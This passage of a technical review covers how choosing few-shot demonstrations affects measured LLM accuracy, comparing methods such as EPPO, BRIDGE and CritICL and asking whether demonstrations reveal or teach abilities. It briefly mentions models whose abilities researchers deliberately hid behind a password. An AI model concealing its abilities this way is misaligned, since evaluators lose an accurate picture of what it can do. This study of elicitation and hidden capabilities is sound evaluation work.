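On six datasets, GPT-3.5 averaged 69.8% with this method and 67.9% with random examples. The lead was 2.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 0.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the model already scored 87.3% with random examples. Voting doesn't explain the difference, because with random examples the model also answered each question three times, with new examples each time, and the final answer was chosen by vote. The method needs only one extra model call per question, for the initial answer without demonstrations.

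The method was compared with the average random set, not the best of many. But it could benefit less from luck than a search can, because it never used the correct answers to compare prompts. Qin and colleagues tested it on up to 2,000 questions per dataset and repeated each experiment five times, so the 1.9-point average lead is probably real for GPT-3.5.

It is much less clear whether the lead extends to other models. With GPT-4, the method scored 75.4% and choosing similar examples scored 73.9%, on 200 questions per dataset, but the test didn't include randomly chosen examples. In the 2024 long-prompt study, the lead over random choice disappeared. That study used both newer models and many more examples, so either change could be the reason.

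### Evolutionary search for one fixed set

A fixed set is easier to reuse than a new set for every question, but finding a good one takes many trials. Videau, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Pre-Prompt Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, treat the search as a problem of evolution. Their method, EPPO, has several versions. The simplest works like this:

1. Number the solved examples in a pool of about 1,000, so that a short list such as 412, 87, 903, 15 describes a prompt.
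2. Start with a random list and score it on about 500 selection questions.
3. Replace one or more of the numbers at random, and score the new list on the same questions.
4. Keep the new list if it does at least as well as the old one.
5. Repeat up to a set limit, usually 50 or 100 times, and test the winner on held-out questions.

On GSM8K, Llama 2 70B scored 68.2% with four evolved examples and 56.8% with a standard hand-written prompt. The paper's claimed gain of more than 10 points comes from this comparison. But a second hand-written prompt, with longer solutions, scored 66.5%. The evolved sets also tended to contain long solutions with many steps, so most of the gain on GSM8K may come from using longer solutions, which people had already found to help. The search had a larger advantage over the better hand-written prompt on MathQA, where it scored 34.1% and the two hand-written prompts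 scored 25.4% and 21.9%.

Videau and colleagues also compared their evolutionary algorithm with random search at an equal budget. The scores are for Llama 2 70B on held-out GSM8K problems after 100 trials, and the evolved scores are the range over four versions of the algorithm.

| Selection questions | Examples in prompt | Best of random search | Evolved sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixteenth of the training set | 4 | 66.3% | 66.2–67.5% |
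| One-sixteenth of the training set | 8 | 65.8% | 65.3–67.5% |
| One-sixteenth of the training set | 12 | 66.3% | 65.2–66.1% |
| One-sixteenth of the training set | 16 | 64.4% | 62.0–67.6% |
| Full training set | 8 | 66.0% | 67.5–68.7% |
| Full training set | 12 | 67.1% | 67.1–67.5% |

Evolution did not reliably beat random search with the smaller selection set. When it used the full training set and eight examples, all four versions beat random search, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. However, GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the researchers ran few repeats. Evolution may be slightly better with many selection questions, but the evidence is weak.

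Results from the smaller selection set also show that the higher selection score from a more effective search can be mostly luck. With eight examples, the simplest version of EPPO scored 51.7% on the selection questions and random search scored 46.6%. That 5-point lead disappeared on the test questions, which were easier overall, where EPPO scored 65.3% and random search 65.8%.

The search takes a lot of computation for such small differences. A hundred trials on 500 questions require about 50,000 answers. With Llama 2 70B, 50 trials took about three hours on 64 GPUs, and the longest run on the full training set took about two days on 160 GPUs. The selected demonstrations may also not help another model. The set evolved for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 12.4% on GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter version, below the 14.1% of the standard hand-written prompt.

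### Alternating selection and generation

A search can improve the contents of the demonstrations as well as the choice among them. BRIDGE, which Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, introduced, alternates between the two:

1. The model solves a set of training questions, and the program keeps the correct solutions as the candidate pool.
2. The program tries 16 random subsets of the pool as demonstrations and scores each on the selection questions.
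3. It fits a statistical model that predicts a subset's score from the examples in it, and uses this to choose 16 more subsets. It favours small ones, partly to reduce overfitting.
4. It puts the best subset in the prompt, and the model solves the training questions again. The new correct solutions replace the old pool.
5. The cycle repeats for up to three rounds.

The main experiments used 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Each task had 75 training questions, which also served as the selection set, and usually 100 held-out test questions. The standard version therefore needs about 2,400 answers per search and about 5,000 for two full rounds.

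Wan and colleagues mainly compared BRIDGE with a prompt containing every training question that the model had initially solved. They also tested two simpler versions of BRIDGE. One regenerated the solutions without selecting among them, and the other replaced the guided search with 32 random subsets. The figures below are average test accuracies after two rounds.

| Method | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
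|---|---|---|
| All initially correct solutions | 79.6% | 80.3% |
| Regeneration without selection | 82.4% | 80.7% |
| Regeneration with random search | 84.8% | 83.0% |
| Full BRIDGE | 87.1% | 83.8% |

Combined with regeneration, random search produced about 70% of the total gain for Pro and nearly 80% for Flash. Wan and colleagues call it "a remarkably strong baseline". Guided search added 2.3 points for Pro and 0.8 for Flash. With about 1,600 test questions, each average has a standard error of a little under one point, so the gain for Flash could easily be chance. The gain for Pro is more convincing, though it was measured after two rounds, the best stopping point on the test. After a third search, the lead over random search was 1.5 points.

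The benefit was also uneven across tasks. Before any regeneration, the first search raised Pro's average by 2.5 points, and more than four-fifths of that gain came from one task, tracking seven objects as people swap them. On that task, Pro scored 62.3% with 58 demonstrations and 95.8% with the two that the search chose. In the next round, it scored 100% with a single demonstration. Random search found almost equally good sets. On the other 15 tasks, the first search raised accuracy by an average of only 0.4 points.

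Part of the benefit on that task may come from having few demonstrations rather than the right ones. Wan and colleagues cite the task as a case where adding more of the original examples could lower accuracy. But scores were 55.8% with ten varied examples and 60.2% with ten similar ones, so cutting the number to ten was not enough. Nobody reports results for one or two random examples.

BRIDGE's results are compatible with the long-prompt null result. Wan and colleagues also tested selecting similar examples and varied examples on the same 16 tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These selections averaged 78.4% to 79.1%, slightly below the 79.6% from using every correct solution. Rules of this kind choose examples by what they look like, so they cannot reveal that a particular solution makes the model fail or that one solution is enough, as a search that measures accuracy can.

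The gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. Two rounds raised Pro from 63.8% to 64.7% on the competition problems of MATH. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 73.3% on GSM-Hard, which puts large and unusual numbers into school problems. Using 128 labelled questions, BRIDGE reached 62.0% on a test of writing database queries. Fine-tuning the same model produced 61.3% with 4,096 questions and 63.8% with all 9,428.

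### Learning from smaller models' mistakes

*CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that selects demonstrations of failure. CritICL collects mistakes from smaller models in the same family as the tested model, whereas the error-driven arithmetic loop of Fioravanti and colleagues corrects the tested model's own mistakes. Three small models answer about 15,000 training problems five times each. GPT-4o-mini then labels every wrong answer with the kinds of mistake it contains and writes a critique.

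The prompt for the larger model contains up to five of these wrong answers with their critiques. In the static version, they illustrate the small models' most common mistakes. In the dynamic version, the larger model first predicts which mistakes it might make on the question, and the program retrieves matching critiques. The method depends on models in the same family making similar mistakes. Wu and colleagues ranked mistakes by frequency and found a correlation of 0.91 between the small Qwen models and Qwen2.5-72B, but below 0.5 between Qwen and Llama models.

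On five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 59.2% with the static version and 55.1% with five random, correctly solved examples. For Qwen2.5-32B, the paper lists overall scores of 49.8% and 45.0%, but the individual test scores behind the 49.8% actually average 48.9%. The static version therefore leads by about 4 points for both models.

Those comparisons change both the content of the examples and the method of choosing them. Another experiment separates the two by picking critiques at random from the same collection. Its table is labeled with the 72-billion-parameter model, but the CritICL scores match those of the 32-billion-parameter model, so the figures are probably for the smaller model.

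| Five examples in the prompt | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Random correct solutions | 90.3% | 54.6% |
| Random critiques | 87.4% | 53.1% |
| Critiques selected by kind of mistake | 93.6% | 59.2% |

Selected critiques did much better than ordinary solutions, while random critiques did slightly worse. If the figures are sound, the gain depended on choosing the right mistakes. This is the clearest reported advantage for failure-based selection, but the comparison was again with ordinary random choice, not the best of many random sets.

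Some of these numbers may be unreliable. Without demonstrations, Qwen2.5-32B scored only 42.1% on MATH, while Chen and colleagues' much smaller Qwen2.5 model reached 79% on unaltered MATH problems after further training. Answer format or a length limit may have greatly lowered the score in the CritICL set-up, and demonstrations could have recovered some of the lost points. Three of the five tests are also competitions with few problems. On AIME 2025, the 4.8-point lead for the larger model amounts to fewer than two problems. Wu and colleagues describe the answers as deterministic, so a score on 30 problems should be a multiple of about 3.3%, but the reported 24.6% is not.

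CritICL takes little compute to use once the collection exists. On MATH, the static version averaged 3,768 tokens per question for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 3,635 for five random examples and 4,814 for a vote over five answers. Building the collection takes a lot of compute, since small models must generate over 220,000 answers before GPT-4o-mini writes any critiques.

### Conditions that favour selection

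All four methods were evaluated on questions outside the selection data, so simple selection bias cannot explain their gains. They were not all compared with the same kind of random baseline.

| Method | Random rival | Lead in points | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Demonstration Selection | Ordinary random sets, with equal voting | 1.9 | GPT-3.5 |
| CritICL | Five random correct solutions | about 4 | Qwen2.5 32B and 72B |
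| EPPO | Best set from 100 random trials | −2.4 to 3.1 | Llama 2 70B |
| BRIDGE | Best of 32 random sets in each round | 0.8 and 2.3 | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro |

When random search had the same budget, more elaborate search usually beat it by less than 3 points and sometimes lost. Much of the value comes from trying many sets and measuring them, which any evaluator with enough labelled questions can do. If the 2.3-point spread that Li and colleagues measured were real, picking the best of 32 random sets by score on 75 questions each would gain about 2 points over an average set.

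A model also needs room to improve. BRIDGE raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores by an average of 2.7 points on the five tasks where it already exceeded 90%, and by 9.7 points on the other eleven. But a low starting score is not enough, since Pro had plenty of room to improve on MATH and gained less than a point.

The kind of task may explain that difference. BRIDGE's three largest gains came on tasks that involved tracking swapped objects, completing sequences of brackets and identifying shapes from drawing commands. In each, one reliable procedure works for nearly every question, so one good solution can show the model what to do. MATH covers many topics, and no small set of solutions can demonstrate a method for each. The altered arithmetic of Fioravanti and colleagues is closer to the bracket task, because one unfamiliar rule applies throughout. This pattern comes from comparing separate experiments,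 and nobody has tested it directly.

The type of task may help explain the mixed results for reasoning models. On a competition problem, a strong reasoning model can already use many methods, and a long solution to a similar problem can interfere with its reasoning. On altered arithmetic, short examples show how to apply a rule that conflicts with the model's training, which may be why they helped DeepSeek-reasoner. Since demonstrations can help or hurt a reasoning model, evaluators should always include a zero-shot arm when testing one.

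None of these comparisons used a leading model of late 2026. CritICL is recent, but the Qwen and Llama models it used date from 2024. The results for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are mainly of historical interest, since newer models solve nearly all of GSM8K without help. Finding out whether selection beats random choice for a current model requires a new test on questions that the model still gets wrong.

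A small pilot can indicate whether a search is worthwhile. The evaluator runs the zero-shot prompt and about ten random sets of different sizes on the same few hundred questions. If their scores differ by no more than the noise in the test, a longer search will probably find little, although it could still turn up a rare set that works unusually well. If a few sets score far above the rest, as they did for the swapped objects, random search is a sensible first method.

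## Whether demonstrations reveal an ability or teach it

Gemini 1.5 Pro solved every swapped-objects question with one demonstration it had written itself, so it can hardly have learned a new method from the prompt. Other demonstrations come from people or a program and may contain something the model could not have worked out alone. If demonstrations only show which task and format the evaluator wants, a higher score reveals an ability the model already had, but if they supply the method, the score measures how well the model learns from its prompt.

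Whether demonstrations reveal an ability or teach it affects who could misuse a model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, one that a model has but does not show in a simple test. Teaching a model a new ability takes more information, which makes the barrier higher and easier to predict. The paper is about fine-tuning, but the same reasoning applies to prompts. If the selected demonstrations in the invented intrusion test only clarified the task, an attacker might do as well with a better-worded request. If they taught the model how to break in, the attacker would need solved examples of break-ins.

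### Format, task, rule and facts

A demonstration can convey at least four things: the format of the answer, which task the evaluator means, the rule or procedure, and facts. All four could matter in this algebra problem, which again gives addition priority over multiplication:

```
4 + x * m = 16, where m is the number of moons of Mars
```

Mars has two moons, so the altered rule gives (4 + x) * 2 = 16 and x = 4. The ordinary rule gives x = 6. A model given only this line could write its answer in a form the grading program cannot read, solve for m instead of x, multiply before adding, or get the number of moons wrong. A solved example could fix any of these mistakes, so a higher score does not show which one it fixed. An evaluator can find out by supplying one piece of information at a time instead of a full demonstration.

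| What the example may convey | Control |
|---|---|
| Answer format | Ask for a last line with "x =" and a whole number |
| Task | Add "Find x", or show similar equations with random answers |
| Rule | State in full that addition comes before multiplication, without worked steps |
| Procedure | List the steps in words: divide by m, then subtract 4 |
| Fact | State that Mars has two moons |

If stating the rule raises accuracy as much as the demonstrations do, the model could already apply the rule and only needed to be told to use it. If worked examples raise accuracy more than stating the rule does, they may have taught a procedure, or they may have kept the model from reverting to the usual order.

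The arithmetic experiment by Fioravanti and colleagues included this control, because every prompt stated the rule, even in the zero-shot arm. The demonstrations therefore cannot have produced DeepSeek-reasoner's 20-point gain by showing it which rule applied. The gain could have come from the answer format, the worked steps or a stronger reminder of the rule, and the experiment cannot separate these.

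Extra text can also help without conveying any of the four. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario*, trained a small BERT model to find names in sentences, using about five examples of each kind of name. Adding demonstrations to every input raised its F1 score, which combines the share of names it found with the share of its labels that were right, from 28.7 to 46.3. Demonstrations with deliberately wrong labels raised it to 46.2, and random words raised it to 41.3. The model was trained with the same added text that it saw in the test, so the gains did not come from prompting alone. Ordinary demonstrations added less than 2 points with a stronger model, RoBERTa. Still, random words of the same length are an easy control to add.

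### Counting the information a model absorbs

Two models can have the same zero-shot score and the same final score even if one had a latent ability and the other had to learn from scratch. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure for fine-tuning that can tell such cases apart. Before the model trains on each example, the evaluator records how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's own predictions. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 50% costs one bit, and an answer it is sure of costs almost nothing. The excess description length is

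EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L), summed over the training examples

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the answer to example *i* just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the average cost of a new answer for the fully trained model.

In an invented example, two models start out guessing at yes-or-no questions, with a loss of one bit per answer. Each trains on 100 examples and ends at a loss of 0.1 bits per answer. The first reaches that level after a single example, so its EDL is 0.9 bits. The second keeps guessing for 50 examples and then drops to the same level, so its EDL is 45 bits. The first pattern suggests that training revealed a latent ability, and the second suggests that training taught it. Training on random labels gives an EDL near zero because the loss on new answers doesn't fall.

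However, fast improvement doesn't prove that a model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about which rule generated the data. A model that has never seen the altered order of operations could, in principle, identify it from a single solved equation. Donoway and colleagues also show that learning the answer format produces a brief early improvement, separate from any gain in capability. Their bit counts describe changes to a model's weights, so they don't apply directly to demonstrations in a prompt.

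### Examples with random labels

Random labels in a prompt cannot teach the model which answers are correct. Yet *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) cites earlier findings that examples with random labels or invalid reasoning can still work well. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations remains when the labels are random, using Llama 3.1 base models, which are trained only to predict text.

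The models had to judge statements true or false. On GSM8K, for example, they judged whether a proposed solution was right. On Alpaca they judged which of two replies to a user people had preferred, and on TruthfulQA whether a reply to a question that invites a common misconception was true. Shrivastava and colleagues drew examples at random and labelled half of them true and half false, regardless of the facts. They reported the share of the gap that this recovered:

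(A_random − A_zero) / (A_correct − A_zero)

A_zero is zero-shot accuracy, A_random is accuracy with random labels, and A_correct is accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. The share ranged from 53% to 93% with two randomly labelled examples in the prompt.

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within 1 point of few-shot prompting with correct labels. Correct labels mattered more on GSM8K. Half of the proposed solutions in that test were right, so the zero-shot accuracy of about 51% was little better than guessing. Examples with random labels raised accuracy to at most about 61%, and examples with correct labels raised it to about 68%. About 10 of the 17 points gained therefore did not depend on correct labels.

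These results are strong evidence that the simple test understated what the models could do, but weaker evidence about the models most people use, which are trained to follow instructions. A base model often continues a question instead of answering it, so examples can help a lot by clarifying the format and task. A model trained to follow instructions needs less of this clarification. Small details of the prompt also mattered. Removing a stray space that earlier work had left at the end helped the random-label prompts more than the zero-shot ones.

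Random labels can also lower accuracy. On a fourth task, judging which of two blog posts a man had written, the model did significantly worse with randomly labeled examples than with no examples. Zero-shot accuracy was already about 75%, and many correctly labeled examples raised it only to about 78%. Examples could do little to clarify the task, so the wrong labels may have only misled the model.

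### The model's own answers as examples

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round become the examples for the next:

1. The model labels a random batch of training questions with no demonstrations.
2. The program picks eight of these predictions, four "true" and four "false", and puts them in the prompt as if they were correct.
3. The model labels a new batch of questions with that prompt.
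4. The program puts 128 of the new predictions in the prompt, again half of each kind, and the model answers the test questions.

On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the level reached with correct labels. Accuracy on GSM8K took at least two rounds to improve much, while on the blog posts one round was enough to match the accuracy with correct labels. Further rounds added at most 1 or 2 points.

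Between rounds, a stronger version also made the predictions consistent with one another. For example, two proposed solutions to a problem that reach different numbers cannot both be right, so the program kept "true" only for the number the model was most confident in. This version recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. The TruthfulQA result is probably too high, because the program used the correct labels to decide which predictions had to agree.

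Bootstrapping is a form of iterative selection, but it adds much less outside information than the arithmetic loop, which attaches a correct solution to every problem the model fails. In bootstrapping, the labels come from the model, constrained only by the consistency rule and the even split between true and false, so an improvement is hard to explain as teaching. BRIDGE adds an intermediate amount of outside information, since the model writes the solutions but the program keeps only the correct ones.

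The advantage of correct labels grew with the number of training examples. With about 2,000 examples, fine-tuning on labels from the stronger version of bootstrapping achieved over 90% of the gain from fine-tuning on correct labels. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly did not improve and some fell to near-chance accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger runs probably taught the model something new, which is the natural reading. The comparison involved fine-tuning, so it does not show how many demonstrations a prompt would need to have the same effect.

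### When correct labels identify the task

Correct labels can be essential even if they teach the model nothing new, because several tasks may fit the same unlabelled examples. Anthropic, describing a related label-free method, gives the example of someone who happens to prefer poems about the sun. The method cannot discover this preference, so it does no better than chance. A model could presumably recognise a poem about the sun, and a few correct labels would show it what the person wanted.

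In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in random-label prompts, bootstrapped prompts and methods that read a model's internal activity. One dataset contained politicians' statements and similar claims, each with unrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, answers from the random-label and bootstrapped prompts matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. The researchers also added a character to the mathematics problems. The character agreed with one of the two proposed solutions, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than 10 points. Changing the tense of a solution usually lowered scores by less than 2 points.

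Most methods therefore seem to pick up whatever feature stands out most to the model, whether or not it is the one the evaluator wants. Shrivastava and colleagues state that their 2026 random-label results came from tasks where correctness stood out, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had a definite answer. On harder datasets, a random-label prompt may fail because the model lacks the ability or because it is answering a different question. The gain from correct labels would count as teaching only in the first case.

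### Finding the way on an unseen grid

In the random-label experiments, the model could draw on what it had learned in training about mathematics or helpful replies. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, used a task in which everything specific to the question is in the prompt. A program places the names of fruits on a grid and walks at random from one to a neighbouring one. The model sees the list of fruits visited, but not the grid. It then sees a few pairs that show a move of two steps to the right, and has to complete another pair. A small invented version looks like this:

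```
Hidden grid
apple   lime    plum
fig     pear    date
grape   melon   berry

Prompt
Walk: apple, lime, plum, date, berry, melon, pear, fig, grape, fig, apple
apple -> plum
fig -> date
grape ->
```

The answer is "berry". The real grids had 15 to 25 fruits, and the walks had 48 to 80 steps. Each demonstration was a complete solved puzzle with the fruits in different places, so it could not reveal anything about the test grid. The zero-shot prompt still contained the walk and the example pairs for the test question.

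Matsutani and colleagues tested three Qwen3 base models with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations, on five grid shapes with 300 questions each. Demonstrations improved accuracy for every model on every shape, though the gains gradually levelled off. Demonstrations helped even when their grid shapes differed from the test question's.

Much of the gain came from a shortcut. On the four-by-four grid, the six example pairs and the test fruit use 13 of the 16 names, and the answer is always one of the remaining three. A model that learns this pattern from the demonstrations can guess among those three and be right 33% of the time without using any fruit's location, compared with about 6% for a guess among all 16.

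To test for this, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the test question so that it no longer showed which fruits are neighbours. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before, so most of their accuracy cannot have depended on the grid. The researchers also changed the demonstrations. Accuracy fell substantially when they left out the walks, further when they kept the walks but replaced the answers in the pairs with random fruits, and furthest when they left out the pairs. Random answers were nearly as good as correct ones on Alpaca, but here they removed much of the benefit and also broke the pattern that makes elimination possible.

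They also split accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (share of answers among the three remaining fruits) × (share of those that are correct)

Elimination raises only the first part. If the model then guesses, the second stays at 33%. With demonstrations, the second part rose above 33%, slightly for a small Llama model and much more for larger ones. The paper concludes that elimination explains a large part of the improvement but not all of it.

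The clearest evidence comes from three commercial models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. Matsutani and colleagues told them to answer with only a fruit and limited the length of their replies. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, far more than a model could get by elimination and guessing on the four-by-four grid. Shuffling the walk clearly worsened these models' performance, so they were using information about the grid.

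The researchers then looked for signs that the Qwen3 models already had the ability before seeing any demonstrations. They trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to tell which fruits were neighbours. The probe worked about equally well with 0 and 32 demonstrations. The models seem to build a map from the walk whether or not they have seen a solved puzzle, but to need examples before they use it well. If so, the demonstrations mainly reveal an existing ability rather than teach a new one.

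A second experiment tested whether the models used the map by comparing the damage from erasing the part of the activity that encoded it with the damage from erasing a random part of the same size. Relative to random erasure, erasing the map did more damage with 16 demonstrations than with none in all 15 combinations of model and grid shape, and the difference was significant in 12.

But the absolute figures make this harder to interpret. For the smallest model on the four-by-four grid, erasing the map lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.117 with no demonstrations and 0.106 with 16. The drop from the random erasure shrank from 0.221 to 0.052, so the relative increase came entirely from the model becoming less sensitive to random erasure. Random erasure may still be a fair baseline, since demonstrations could make a model more robust in general, but the relative increase is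 not direct evidence that this model relied more on its map.

More demonstrations also helped on visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI tests, on choosing actions on websites, and on finding legal moves in the board game Othello. These results are weaker evidence about why the demonstrations helped. On ARC-AGI, for example, the models so rarely produced a fully correct grid that the researchers scored individual cells, and copying the input grid gets more than half of the cells right. The demonstrations may have helped mainly by showing what a plausible output looks like.

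### Stored knowledge and similar examples

The choice of demonstrations can affect how much a model draws on what it learned in training. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, argue that choosing examples similar to the test question works partly because it helps the model use knowledge it already has. If the question is "Which river flows through Vienna?", an example about Paris and the Seine shows that the answer should be the name of a river, but the model must still recall the Danube. An example about Budapest and the Danube contains the answer. Both examples would raise accuracy, but the second may do so by supplying the fact rather than helping the model recall it.

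If an evaluator replaced the name of every city and river with a meaningless string such as "7f3a", the model could not have learned anything about the strings in training, and they would resemble each other only by accident. Saglam and Kalogerias argue that choosing similar examples would then be no better than choosing at random. They did not test this, and the claim may be too strong for tasks where similar questions also share a form or a procedure. An evaluator could test it by comparing similar and random examples on the same questions, first with real names and then with meaningless strings. Any advantage of similar examples that disappeared with the strings would have depended on the meaning of the names.

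The argument is less relevant to methods that choose examples by the model's answers or confidence, such as the arithmetic loop, where there are no facts about the world to recall.

ICLEval, the test Saglam and Kalogerias used, already replaces facts with meaningless strings. Its 2,040 questions require a model to copy text exactly or work out a rule from the examples. Llama 3.1 8B answered 67% correctly on average across the 12 tasks, so even a small model can take a good deal of information from a prompt. But it didn't necessarily learn every procedure from the prompt. One task is to remove duplicates from a list, which surely appeared in its training data, so the examples may only show that this familiar procedure applies.

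Saglam and Kalogerias also tried to get more from the same examples. Their method adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, without changing its text, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the answers already shown. This raised average accuracy by 3 to 7 points on three small models. Because the method adds no examples, they attribute the gains to latent ability. Gemma 2 2B started at 3% on two tasks. The method raised its accuracy to 12% on one and left the other unchanged, which they take to mean that the model had a latent ability for only the first. That reasoning is close to circular, because the only evidence of the latent ability is the improvement it is supposed to explain. The rise from 3% to 12% is also only nine more correct answers out of 100.

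### Statements an evaluator can make

The controls are most useful together. The results below are invented, for a large set of problems like the one about Mars. Each row adds to or changes the prompt in the row above.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Problem only | 15% |
| Format and task stated | 35% |
| Rule and facts stated too | 62% |
| Ten of the model's own unchecked solutions added | 76% |
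| Ten correct solutions in their place | 80% |

The second row lets the evaluator say that the model misunderstood what to do on the first test, which hid its ability. The third row shows that the model can apply an unfamiliar rule once it has the rule and the facts. The evaluator can't say that the model knew those facts unless a separate question about Mars's moons confirmed it. The evaluator can describe the next 14 points as latent ability, because the model wrote the added solutions and nobody had corrected them.

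The correct solutions may have added the last 4 points by teaching the model a step it usually gets wrong, or just by being clearer. The accurate claim is therefore that the model reaches 80% when given ten correct solutions. The size of each gain also depends on the order of the rows. A worked solution shows the format as well as the method, so it would have added more if it had come first.

Real evidence supports similarly limited conclusions. If random labels produce most of a gain, that part of the gain did not require correct labels. If random labels produce no gain, correct labels still may not have taught the model anything, because they may only have identified the task. A successful probe shows that information is present in the model's activity, but an intervention with a convincing baseline is needed to show that the model uses it. Models whose abilities researchers hid behind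 a password are unusual because the researchers knew in advance that the abilities were there.

A safety evaluator can act without knowing whether the demonstrations revealed the ability or taught it, because the model in the intrusion example scores 68% either way. The evaluator's report should still state what the demonstrations contained and which controls scored nearly as high. If a one-sentence instruction reaches 66%, almost anyone could get that performance.

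## Demonstrations easier than the test questions

An evaluation that puts easy examples in the prompt and then asks hard questions still measures accuracy on hard questions. In the arithmetic experiment, Google's reasoning model Flash Thinking saw ten demonstrations with one level of brackets, then solved an average of 87.0% of the 200 problems in db(2,20), which have two levels.

A score obtained with easier demonstrations is therefore as good a lower bound on the model's best accuracy as a score from any other demonstrations. It is misleading only if the evaluator uses it to support a claim about something other than the hard questions in the test. The evidence is mixed on whether easy examples usually help more than hard ones.

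### Four ways to overstate accuracy

With demonstrations from the same easy source, Flash Thinking scored 97.2% on db(1,6) and 58.5% on db(3,20). An evaluator measuring how well it handles three levels of brackets could make four mistakes.

The simplest mistake is to report accuracy on the easy questions used to choose the demonstrations. Flash Thinking gets about 97% of such questions right, almost 39 points above its accuracy on db(3,20). This error would remain even if the evaluator removed all selection bias by testing on fresh easy questions.

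A score that pools easy and hard problems means little unless the mix is stated. For the same model, an equal mix of db(1,6) and db(3,20) would give 78%, and a mix with four easy problems for every hard one would give 89%.

An evaluator might also extrapolate to an untested difficulty. Accuracy was 97% with one level of brackets and 87% with two, so a straight line predicts 77% with three. Counting operations gives a better estimate. Under Fioravanti and colleagues' formulas for their problem generator, an average expression has about 2.6 operations in db(1,6), 7 in db(2,20) and 20 in db(3,20). If every operation were equally likely to cause an error, 87% on db(2,20) would imply about 68% on db(3,20), which is still nearly 10 points too high.

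Finally, the evaluator could try both easy and test-level demonstrations on the test questions and report only the better score. If both kinds gave a true accuracy of 80%, the better of two independent scores on 200 questions each would average about 81.6%. This is a small case of the best-of-many bias, and the bias would be larger if the evaluator also tried several formats or numbers of examples.

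### Supervision gap recovered

The best-known evidence for using easy examples comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They studied how to get good answers to problems so hard that people struggle to write correct solutions. They put either easy or hard examples in the prompt, tested the model only on hard questions, and compared both scores with a zero-shot score. Their main results are for Llama 2 70B, now an old model.

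The study used seven measures of difficulty across four datasets: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how difficult the question was for smaller models. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose on every measure, but the questions rated hardest often differed from one measure to another.

| Dataset | Easy | Hard |
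|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | High school | College |
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no trivia | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps |

To summarise the results, Hase and colleagues define the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (Easy − Zero-shot) / (Hard − Zero-shot)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions, and "Easy" and "Hard" refer to the examples. If a model scored 40% zero-shot, 48% with easy examples and 50% with hard ones, the SGR would be 8/10, or 80%. An SGR of 0% means that easy examples didn't improve on zero-shot accuracy, and 100% means that they helped as much as hard ones.

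With eight or ten examples in the prompt, the SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. On ARC and MMLU, easy and hard examples worked equally well. The results were averaged over five random draws of examples, so the comparison isolates the effect of difficulty, which the arithmetic experiment could not do.

The advantage shrank as the difficulty gap grew. For college questions, the SGR was 74% with grade 8 examples and 57% with grade 3 examples. The school examples came from ARC and the college questions from MMLU, so the change of dataset may explain part of the shortfall from 100%. The drop from 74% to 57% is better evidence of the effect of difficulty, because both sets of examples came from ARC.

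Showing the answer format does not fully explain why easy examples help. Hase and colleagues tested this with trivially simple questions in the same format as the test, and accuracy still depended on how hard the examples were. They think easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and they do not claim that ten examples taught it a new skill.

Easy examples can also be a practical choice, because experts make more mistakes on hard problems. In a related experiment, Hase and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. For hard MMLU questions, training it on easy data with 10% wrong labels worked better than training it on hard data with 20% wrong labels. An evaluator who cannot get reliable solutions to the hardest problems may therefore lose little by using easier ones.

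### Values above 100%

In the arithmetic experiment, easy demonstrations often did better than test-level ones, which puts the SGR above 100%. For Flash Thinking on db(2,20), with iteratively selected shots from the test distribution as the reference, it is

(0.870 − 0.743) / (0.815 − 0.743) = 0.127 / 0.072 ≈ 176%

The easy shots raised accuracy by 12.7 points and the test-level shots by 7.2, so the gain from the easy shots was 1.76 times as large. The formula uses the test-level shots as the standard of comparison, but they may not be the best examples, so this result doesn't mean that the model exceeded its own ability.

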